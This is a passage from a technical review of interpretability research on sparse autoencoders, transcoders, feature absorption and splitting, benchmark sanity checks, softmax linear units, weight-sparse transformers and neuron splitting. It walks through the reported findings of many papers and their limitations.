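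They propose that the predictable part consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet and dense activity that no short list of directions can describe, while the unpredictable part is mostly error that the autoencoder itself introduces. They tested this by training a new sparse autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

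Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a search for a good combination of latents on each token. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so extra width doesn't help much with the hardest inputs.

### Missing paths and missing explanations

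Attribution graphs lose information in a different way. They include the transcoders' errors as error nodes, which can affect the model's answer but have no labels. An explanation that passes through an error node therefore has a gap.

Shi and colleagues report that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the paths from input to output in an 18-layer model, weighted them by strength, and calculated the share that avoided every error node. The share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents and 37% for separate transcoders of the same total size. Even in the better case, 39% of the weighted paths ran through at least one error node.

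Much of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average length fell from 3.7 to 2.3 steps, while a score for single links rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If we treat the link score as each step's independent chance of avoiding an error node, the chance for a whole path is 0.78^3.7, or 40%, with separate transcoders and 0.80^2.3, or 60%, with the cross-layer transcoder. This rough calculation nearly reproduces the measured scores. Shortening the paths alone would raise the first figure to 56%.

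In the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku cited earlier, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found explanations that satisfied them for about a quarter of prompts. A graph may satisfy a reader even if many minor paths run through error nodes, and a graph with few error nodes may still be too complicated to follow. It would therefore be wrong to add 39% of paths to 19% of variance, or to conclude from the case studies that three quarters of the model's activations are unexplained.

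### What substitution does to the model

A more practical test is to replace the activations at one layer with the rebuilt vector ĥ and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 with their dictionary of 16 million latents, the loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the substitution with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The two results are compatible because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a small fraction of it is large. Suppose, for illustration, that zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats (the usual unit for next-word loss). At a score of 98.2%, the substitution would still raise the loss by 0.18 nats. The model would then give the correct next token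 about 16% less probability on a typical prediction, which is a serious loss of quality for a large model.

The compute equivalent is easier to interpret, but it may make the reconstruction sound worse than it is. Loss usually falls slowly as training compute rises, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. The figure also covers only one layer, five sixths of the way through the model. Reconstructing several layers at once could raise the loss further, since later layers would receive errors from earlier ones.

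Similar reconstruction errors can also raise the model's loss by different amounts, depending on where they occur. Lieberum and colleagues found that their autoencoders left roughly similar shares of variance unexplained at all three sites in a layer, but the loss rose more when they replaced the residual stream than when they replaced the attention or MLP output. They suggest this is because each attention or MLP layer adds only a small amount to the stream, while all later layers depend on the stream. McDougall and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 3.

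### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Squared reconstruction error rewards a dictionary for capturing variance, whether or not the model uses that variance. An on/off feature active on 10% of tokens has a variance of 0.09, while one active on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. If their directions have the same length, the rare feature contributes about 900 times less variance to the activations. Dropping it hardly changes the average error, even if it determines the next word whenever it is active.

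A sparse autoencoder can also use many latents to represent a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the highest variance had no functional effect after the first token position. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents to represent it, while a version trained to preserve the model's predictions used two. McDougall and colleagues similarly finetuned some of their autoencoders with a penalty for changes in the model's predictions.

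A July 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues separates variance from effect more directly. As Shi and colleagues explain, it starts by estimating how small changes in an activation affect the likelihood that the model produces each token, now or later in the text. Averaging these estimates over many contexts gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. These directions outnumber the dimensions and together can span the whole space, so Gurnee and colleagues allowed only sums of a few directions with nonnegative weights. They called the set of such sums J-space.

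They then made a vector for each concept by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 directions captured a median of 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. They swapped this component for the corresponding component of a second concept while the model performed a category-generation task, and the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they instead swapped the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, the second concept appeared in the top five in 5% of trials.

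The method selects directions for their effect on the output, so the small component had an advantage in a test that measures outputs. The remainder may matter for other things, such as grammar or keeping track of position. Gurnee and colleagues used proprietary models and published the work themselves, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. Still, a gap of 59% to 5% is hard to explain if variance measures importance. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance could miss most of what determines an answer, or very little of it. The experiment doesn't show which is typical, because it didn't test whether sparse autoencoders reconstruct the J-space component.

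### The residual is not a measure of superposition

Shi and colleagues conclude that the earlier bound on overlap, d(d − m)/m, neither proves that reconstruction error has a floor nor predicts the floor's height. The bound shows that some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions, but it concerns the error in reading feature values with a linear map. A sparse autoencoder's residual is the error in rebuilding the activation vector, and its encoder is nonlinear, so the bound doesn't establish that interference from features sharing dimensions causes the floor.

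Superposition and reconstruction error can each occur without the other. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane are in superposition, but if only one is active at a time, a dictionary with those three directions can rebuild every activation exactly. Gaussian noise contains no sparse features, yet dictionaries reconstruct it badly, which Gao and colleagues tested as a control. According to Shi and colleagues, doubling the number of latents reduced the error by about 3% on the noise and 16% on GPT-2's activations (converted from the fitted exponents).

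Other faults of the dictionary can add to the residual. An L1 penalty makes latent values too low, dead latents contribute nothing, and a dictionary may need many directions to approximate a feature that follows a curve. All of these can happen even if the model has no more features than dimensions.

The residual shrinks as dictionaries grow, which is somewhat better evidence for a large number of features, because we would expect rarer features to appear as more latents become available. But a wider dictionary can also reduce its error by splitting one feature across several latents, so a smaller residual doesn't show how many of the new latents correspond to features the model uses.

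## Whether the expanded basis shows the network's own features

The last of the five premises holds that a wider, sparse basis recovers the network's features. A dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly and still fail to do this. For example, a dictionary for an activation vector h with m coordinates could have two latents per coordinate, with values ReLU(hᵢ) and ReLU(−hᵢ). These 2m latents give exact reconstruction without any training, but they only restate the vector, and about m of them are active at once.

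Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about the directions. Sparsity has to pick out the right ones, which works only if the sparsest description of the activations uses the network's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a small example where this fails. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each of these six features needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Both reconstruct every input perfectly. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length one and are at right angles, their sum has length 1.41, so the L1 penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to 1.41. The loss is therefore lower for the nine combinations, although the network has six features.

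### How a latent goes silent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that sparsity can also stop a latent that otherwise looks correct from activating on some inputs that have its feature. Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "is the word *short*". Feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, so feature 1 is the parent and feature 2 is the child. Their directions w₁ and w₂ have length one and are at right angles, and each feature has the value 1 when active.

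Now consider a family of dictionaries with two latents, in which δ can be anything from 0 to 1:

- latent 1 reads along w₁ − δw₂ and writes along w₁;
- latent 2 reads along w₂ and writes along w₂ + δw₁.

| Active features | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Parent and child | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ |

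The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so these dictionaries differ only in their sparsity penalty. If the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, the average total of the latents' values is 0.2 + 0.05(2 − δ). This total falls from 0.30 at δ = 0, where the latents match the features, to 0.25 at δ = 1, where latent 1 is zero on "short" and latent 2 reconstructs both features. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

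The example gives latent 2 a small unfair advantage because its direction has a length greater than 1 whenever δ is above 0. With the usual correction for length, the penalty at δ = 1 is 0.271 instead of 0.25, but it still decreases throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only the members of this family and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. But training did produce absorption in a toy experiment, where Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The dictionary recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent. When one feature became the child of another, its latent absorbed the parent, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. Weaker absorption appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

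Four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions are not in superposition, so absorption is a fault of the tool and is not evidence against the first four premises.

### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter. Latent 6510 in one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 seems to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score requires both few false alarms and few misses. But the latent doesn't respond to "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it.

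Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on this word as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

Shi and colleagues report that setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the model's score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before setting it to zero. The model was using the feature "starts with S" on this word, but the latent with that label did not detect it.

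The average absorption rate reached about 0.35 in some dictionaries, and was higher in wider and sparser ones. These rates cover only the first-letter task and depend on thresholds set by hand. Chanin and colleagues think the rates are too low because the measure excludes cases in which several latents absorb a feature together or the main latent responds weakly. But nobody has estimated how often the measure produces false positives.

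Absorption is hard to notice because the texts that activate a latent most strongly can all fit its label. The missed cases appear only when someone searches for inputs that contain the concept but do not activate the latent. Anyone using a latent to monitor for deceptive behaviour would need to do this search, which requires labelled examples.

### Splitting one feature into many

When a dictionary grows, a single latent often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text). In a larger dictionary, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for capital and lower-case L in Gemma. Splits like these are easy to understand and may reflect distinctions the model makes.

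The objective also favours splitting features when the data contains no finer ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied an example of this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, and Shi and colleagues give the details. Each data point comes from one of two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features is two. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

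The reason is probably that two latents can show which cloud a point came from, but describing its position within the cloud takes extra directions. The best of 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions typically accounts for about a tenth of a random vector's squared length. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce its error by fitting noise, and each latent will respond to its own small region of the cloud.

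Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model represents which of the two names came first. This distinction is binary, but the dictionary spread it over at least ten latents, which responded to small, mostly separate sets of sentences with no visible theme. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether such latents have different effects on the model.

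The same dictionaries missed other features. In one attention head, the activations carry both names, and removing either changes the model's answer by about the same amount. The dictionaries found latents for individual names in Mary's role but few for names in John's role. The directions for names in John's role are slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the stronger set of features, the dictionaries found more of the weaker set. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory that the more a feature overlaps with others, the further its recovered value falls below the true one, so the most active latent may not belong to the strongest feature.

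Small dictionaries have the opposite fault. A dictionary with fewer latents than features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. Chanin and colleagues later named this hedging. Whether a merged latent is a mistake depends on whether the network also merges those features, as the networks described earlier do with correlated features when they lack room.

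### Why latents can't be used to count features

If larger dictionaries only added missing features, they would contain every latent in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small.

Some latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error when added to it, so they carried information that it lacked. Most of these had directions with a cosine below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary. Shi and colleagues found that adding all of them lowered the squared error by about 10%. Other latents increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing in another form. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

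Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The second autoencoder's 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance in the first's 49,152 directions, using about four latents per direction. These second-level latents resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries.

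This is good evidence that many latents are not basic units of the dictionary, but weaker evidence about the model. The second autoencoder was trained only on the dictionary's weights, and it left 45% of their variance unexplained. A model could well have a feature for Einstein that points partly towards "scientist".

The number of latents in a dictionary is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features. A dictionary of combinations of ten colours and ten shapes has 100 latents for 20 features, and a dictionary can also miss features, as the inserted latents show. Even millions of working latents therefore can't confirm premise 1. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a single correct list of units exists.

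Latents can also differ between two training runs of the same size. Leask and colleagues compared two runs with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the stable latents, those that recur across runs, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording. Together, however, the unstable latents occupied similar subspaces in every run. This would be expected if the activations determine a small subspace but not the directions within it.

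High agreement between runs isn't always reassuring either. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the reported stability of one design to a starting point that all the runs shared. With independent starting points, the design had no advantage.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each active on 0.6% of inputs, for an average of 20 active features per input. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

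The BatchTopK dictionary explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested groups of latents, did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

TopK's success shows that these activations contained enough information to determine the directions, so the other designs failed because of something in their training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

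A dictionary can explain 67% of the variance even with the wrong directions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we approximate an arbitrary vector in 100 dimensions by repeatedly adding the best of 3,200 random directions. Each step removes about a tenth of the remaining squared length, so 20 steps account for nearly 90% of the total. With 32 directions per dimension, almost any large set of directions can reconstruct well.

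Real layers may be less crowded than the setup Korznikov and colleagues used. Ignoring constants, the formula k log(d/k) gives a width of about 100 for their 20 active features out of 3,200, and 100 is the width they used. For 100 active features out of 73,728, it gives 660, well below Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304. But 73,728 is the size of one of their dictionaries for that model, and the number of features could be much larger.

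In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, which is closer to language, where most concepts are rare. Every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Both tests left out correlations and hierarchies, which would probably make the task harder.

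The chess models described earlier provide a test on trained networks. Karvonen and colleagues matched single latents to properties of the board. Their best dictionary scored 0.48, about half the score of linear probes but well above the 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a chess network with random weights. The dictionaries had clearly captured what the network had learned about the board, but usually without giving each property its own latent. This is a failure only if the network's features are the properties on the researchers' list. A network could, for example, represent a pin or a threatened piece and derive other properties from it.

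The standard benchmarks might not identify a correct dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored a perfect dictionary, which had 4,096 of the true directions in an artificial dataset and returned their exact values. Shi and colleagues report that it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries on a benchmark that removes a misleading cue from a classifier.

### Dictionaries with random parts

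Korznikov and colleagues also asked how much of a dictionary's score on real activations depends on what it has learned. They trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near its random starting values. In one version the latent directions were fixed, and in another the encoder was. In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Their main comparisons were:

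| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in, while leaving the language that people speak there as French.

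These results weaken the case for treating such scores as proof that a dictionary has found the model's features. But the third version, which produced the best results on reconstruction and editing, was not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction that training favours. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still change the directions substantially. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6.

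Concept detection is the weakest of the four tests. In one comparison, a dictionary with fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. All the constrained dictionaries had some trained parts, such as their thresholds. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

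Makelov and colleagues had earlier devised a test that random directions fail. They took pairs of sentences about Mary and John that differed in one respect, such as the order of the names. They then changed a few latents in one sentence's activation and checked whether the model behaved as it would with the other's. When they swapped one feature for another using a supervised dictionary, built from labelled sentences, the model's answer matched the intended one more than 80% of the time.

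Sparse autoencoders trained on such sentences had some success with up to six changes, mainly for the order of the names. Versions with fixed random directions did much worse, so here training had found directions that the model uses. However, autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, the usual training data, did no better than the random versions and often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect. Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned any of these autoencoders thoroughly, and they tested only one task in one small model. Still, the test supports task-specific dictionaries much more than general-purpose ones.

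When Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, they acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computations.

### Features that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction, so no single latent can represent a feature that needs several directions. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 paper by Engels and colleagues that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 Small has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

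If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, two numbers are enough to give each day's position. A dictionary could encode these positions with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, with at most two active at a time. It could instead use seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time, which is sparser and equally accurate. A reader would then find separate latents for "Monday" through "Sunday" and could easily miss that the days form a circle.

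If the position can vary continuously, there is no correct number of latents. When only one latent is active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Each further doubling cuts the error by about three quarters, so a larger dictionary can always reduce the error by using more latents.

Language models seem to have features like this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, found that a model represents a character count along a curve, which it manipulates as it counts. The dictionary's latents divide this curve into segments. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five dictionary designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that adding latents kept improving reconstructions of such shapes long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupies. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries learned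 some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

It is still unclear whether a circle is one feature or many. Prieto and colleagues showed that twelve correlated month features can form a circle when a network compresses them. In that case, twelve latents might be the right answer, and the circle would result from how the network stores the features.

### Nested dictionaries and decomposed weights

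The Matryoshka design was meant to reduce absorption and splitting. It divides the latents into nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the activation using only its own latents. Suppose that in the "short" example, the smallest group contains the parent latent but not the child. When both features are active, this group can supply only (1 − δ)w₁. Absorption then raises the group's squared error by δ² and lowers the penalty by λδ. The net change, δ² − λδ, is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the parent latent keeps 90% of its value on "short" instead of falling to zero.

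The benchmark results are consistent with this. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the size of their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened for every design except Matryoshka. But Matryoshka was also among the designs that recovered almost none of the 3,200 artificial features. Those features had no hierarchy for Matryoshka's nested groups to match. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that the design imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one afterwards doesn't show that the model uses it.

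Parameter decomposition is a larger change because it splits the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues tested it on the 50-neuron network. The method searches for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering on any one input. This ties the components to what the network computes, so a direction with high variance but no effect on the output shouldn't take up hundreds of them.

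It could also give a more meaningful count. If the number of components in use stops growing as researchers allow more, that number probably reflects the network. The number of working latents in a sparse autoencoder is much less informative, since it depends heavily on the training method. But even a stable number would count pieces of computation, and one piece may read or write several features. The 50-neuron network is another reason for caution, because its tidy components made it look more like computation in superposition than it probably was.

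## What it costs to train networks with cleaner features

A dictionary separates features after training without changing the network. A more direct test of the capacity argument is to alter the network so that training produces cleaner features, then measure how much performance drops. If sharing neurons between features saves capacity, discouraging it should raise the loss.

The effect of cleaner features on performance depends on what an experiment holds fixed, which can be the width, the total number of parameters, the number of nonzero parameters or the compute. Cleaner features may lower performance when one of these is fixed and raise it when another is. In the earlier example with two neurons and five features, ruling out sharing raised the loss, but adding a third neuron made up for it.

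### Softmax linear units

In June 2022, a few months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make the neurons of language models more readable by changing one function. In place of a function that acts on each neuron's total xᵢ separately, they used a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

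The fraction multiplying xᵢ is neuron i's share, and the shares of all the neurons add up to 1. With four neurons, the totals (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps 95% of its strength, and an equally strong feature spread over four neurons keeps 25%. This pushes training toward putting each feature on its own neuron.

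The SoLU models had the same width, depth and training settings as the ordinary models. With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. The capacity argument predicts that performance will drop when neurons become more readable.

An extra LayerNorm after the SoLU removed the loss in performance. LayerNorm is a standard step that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. With the extra LayerNorm, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

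Three evaluators measured readability by looking at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron and counted it as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were readable in ordinary networks and about 60% in networks designed for cleaner features. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. The evaluators tested 60 neurons from each network, so the 64-layer result is about 20 readable neurons against 25, and the difference could easily be chance.

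The LayerNorm also helps preserve features that are spread over many neurons, because it can enlarge them again after SoLU shrinks them. SoLU divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels this division, so the model computes the same output as if each neuron had applied xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) on its own. The division changes only the activations that researchers inspect before the LayerNorm. The exponential still puts some pressure on the model to represent features in single neurons, because it exaggerates differences, turning inputs of 4 and 1 into values in a ratio of about 80 to 1.

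Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. When activations were measured after the LayerNorm, weak ones were much more likely than strong ones to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if a readable feature dominated the strong activations while other features shared the weak ones.

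They later became more pessimistic about their readability test because it covers only strong activations, and a neuron that is clean when strongly active may still be mixed when weakly active. The improvement that came without a loss in performance is therefore partly an improvement only in what the test measured. The 30% to 50% penalty is not a clean measure of the effect of removing superposition either. They originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, so some of the penalty may have come from poor training without it. They call the recovery in performance circumstantial evidence for superposition, which seems about right.

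### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense models and removed more weights as training went on, until about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each place where a layer reads, computes or writes.

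With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a feature over many coordinates uses up scarce weights, so the trained network tends to represent each feature in only a few.

The researchers trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that brought the loss down to 0.15, which means giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured the circuit's size by its number of edges, or nonzero weights.

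The results depend on the budget:

| Held fixed | Change | Loss on ordinary code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Fewer nonzero weights | Higher | Smaller |
| Nonzero parameters | Wider layers | Lower | Smaller |
| Loss on ordinary code | Sparse instead of dense | Same | About 16 times smaller |

The first row shows the trade-off expected from the capacity argument. The second shows that widening the model can both lower loss and make circuits smaller. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them and fewer of them per neuron.

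A wider sparse model can hold more information than a narrower one with the same number of nonzero weights, because the positions of those weights also carry information. When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, which is comparable to the memory needed for its value.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, in the third row, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this gap comes from hardware. The fastest circuits in a modern AI chip multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, the units that could skip scattered zeros are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that these units are still faster overall when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but their training method couldn't take advantage of this because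 working out how each weight should change still requires multiplying two dense matrices.

The factor of 100 to 1,000 is thus how much more compute this method needs on current hardware. It doesn't measure how many more neurons or weights a network needs to keep features from sharing neurons. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the factor, but they argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable models.

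#### How clean the circuits are

The circuit for closing a string is an example of what the compute makes possible. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has nine edges. Its main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, few enough that one could plausibly trace what else they do.

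A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error. This is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right, since nobody chose the circuit to explain failures on long lists.

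The representations are still not perfectly clean. Some units have one meaning across all the training data, but others don't, and circuits for harder tasks spread concepts over several units that also serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in a sparse network, or that their models are still too narrow, even with layers thousands of units wide. They also found that training the same architecture on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a change that improves performance doesn't always make circuits cleaner.

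Small circuits can also mislead. Testing a circuit by freezing the unused parts of the model at their average values is less strict than replacing them with the varied values they normally take, and Gao and colleagues found the stricter test much harder to pass. They partly addressed this by showing that deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. Researchers were still debating the point in 2026. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim of interpretability to single weights, but it also cites a post called "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

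Researchers can train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two, and keep using the dense model in practice. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. This approach could limit the extra compute to research, although the sparse model still has to match the dense one closely enough to explain it.

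### Splitting neurons without adding weights

The sparse transformers suggest that width matters separately from the number of nonzero weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in small networks in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. Their method replaces a neuron with two or four sub-neurons. Each sub-neuron keeps a different part of the original neuron's input weights, so no two share an input, and each gets a copy of the original output weights. This adds parameters, so the method removes the smallest weights until the network has as many nonzero parameters as the original.

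The clearest example is a logical task with 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four. The answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one group are on. Each group, or clause, is a feature that the network has to detect. Kong and colleagues compared three networks with the same number of nonzero parameters:

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 78.7% |
| Random split | 16 | 88.7% |
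| Split that keeps clauses together | 16 | 99.4% |

Random splits gave nearly half of the improvement, although they used no information about the clauses.

Splitting each neuron at random reduces interference between clauses, but it also separates inputs that belong to the same clause. Two clauses interfere most directly when one neuron reads all eight of their inputs. If each input goes to one of two sub-neurons at random, the chance that all eight stay together is 1/128, so most of these collisions disappear. But a single clause's four inputs stay together only one time in eight. With eight original neurons, roughly a third of the clauses would have no sub-neuron that reads all four of their inputs, and the network would have to compute those clauses using several sub-neurons. A split that keeps each clause's inputs together avoids this problem.

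Kong and colleagues also report less polysemanticity after splitting. The features' total capacity rose, as measured by Scherlis and colleagues' formula, and the neurons' weight vectors overlapped less. Both measures improve partly by construction. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so splitting raises that limit when there are more clauses than neurons. Sub-neurons from the same neuron share no inputs, so their weight vectors don't overlap at all right after the split. The accuracy gains are more informative, and so is a separate finding that one can recover the correct clauses more reliably from the weights of networks whose splits kept clauses together.

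Extra neurons alone don't explain the gains. Kong and colleagues tested networks with as many sub-neurons and nonzero parameters as the split networks, but let sub-neurons from the same neuron share inputs. These networks generally did worse. The extra bits that weight positions can store don't explain the advantage of a random split either, because its weight positions carry no information about the task.

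Splitting also improved image classification on features from CLIP, an image model. It raised accuracy on datasets with 100 and 1,000 classes, and doubled it in some very narrow networks. Splits based on estimated features did no better than random ones, probably because the estimates didn't match the real features. On one 100-class dataset, splitting a network's 32 neurons into 128 let it match a dense network with 1.2 times as many nonzero parameters. The gains shrank as networks became wider, but they shrank less when the number of classes grew too.

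In these results, the cleaner network was more accurate with the same number of nonzero parameters, so cleaner features don't always reduce performance. This is consistent with the capacity argument. Sharing neurons helps when they are scarce, but splitting them relaxes that limit on width. When weights are scarce and neurons are not, spreading the weights over more neurons can help more than sharing.

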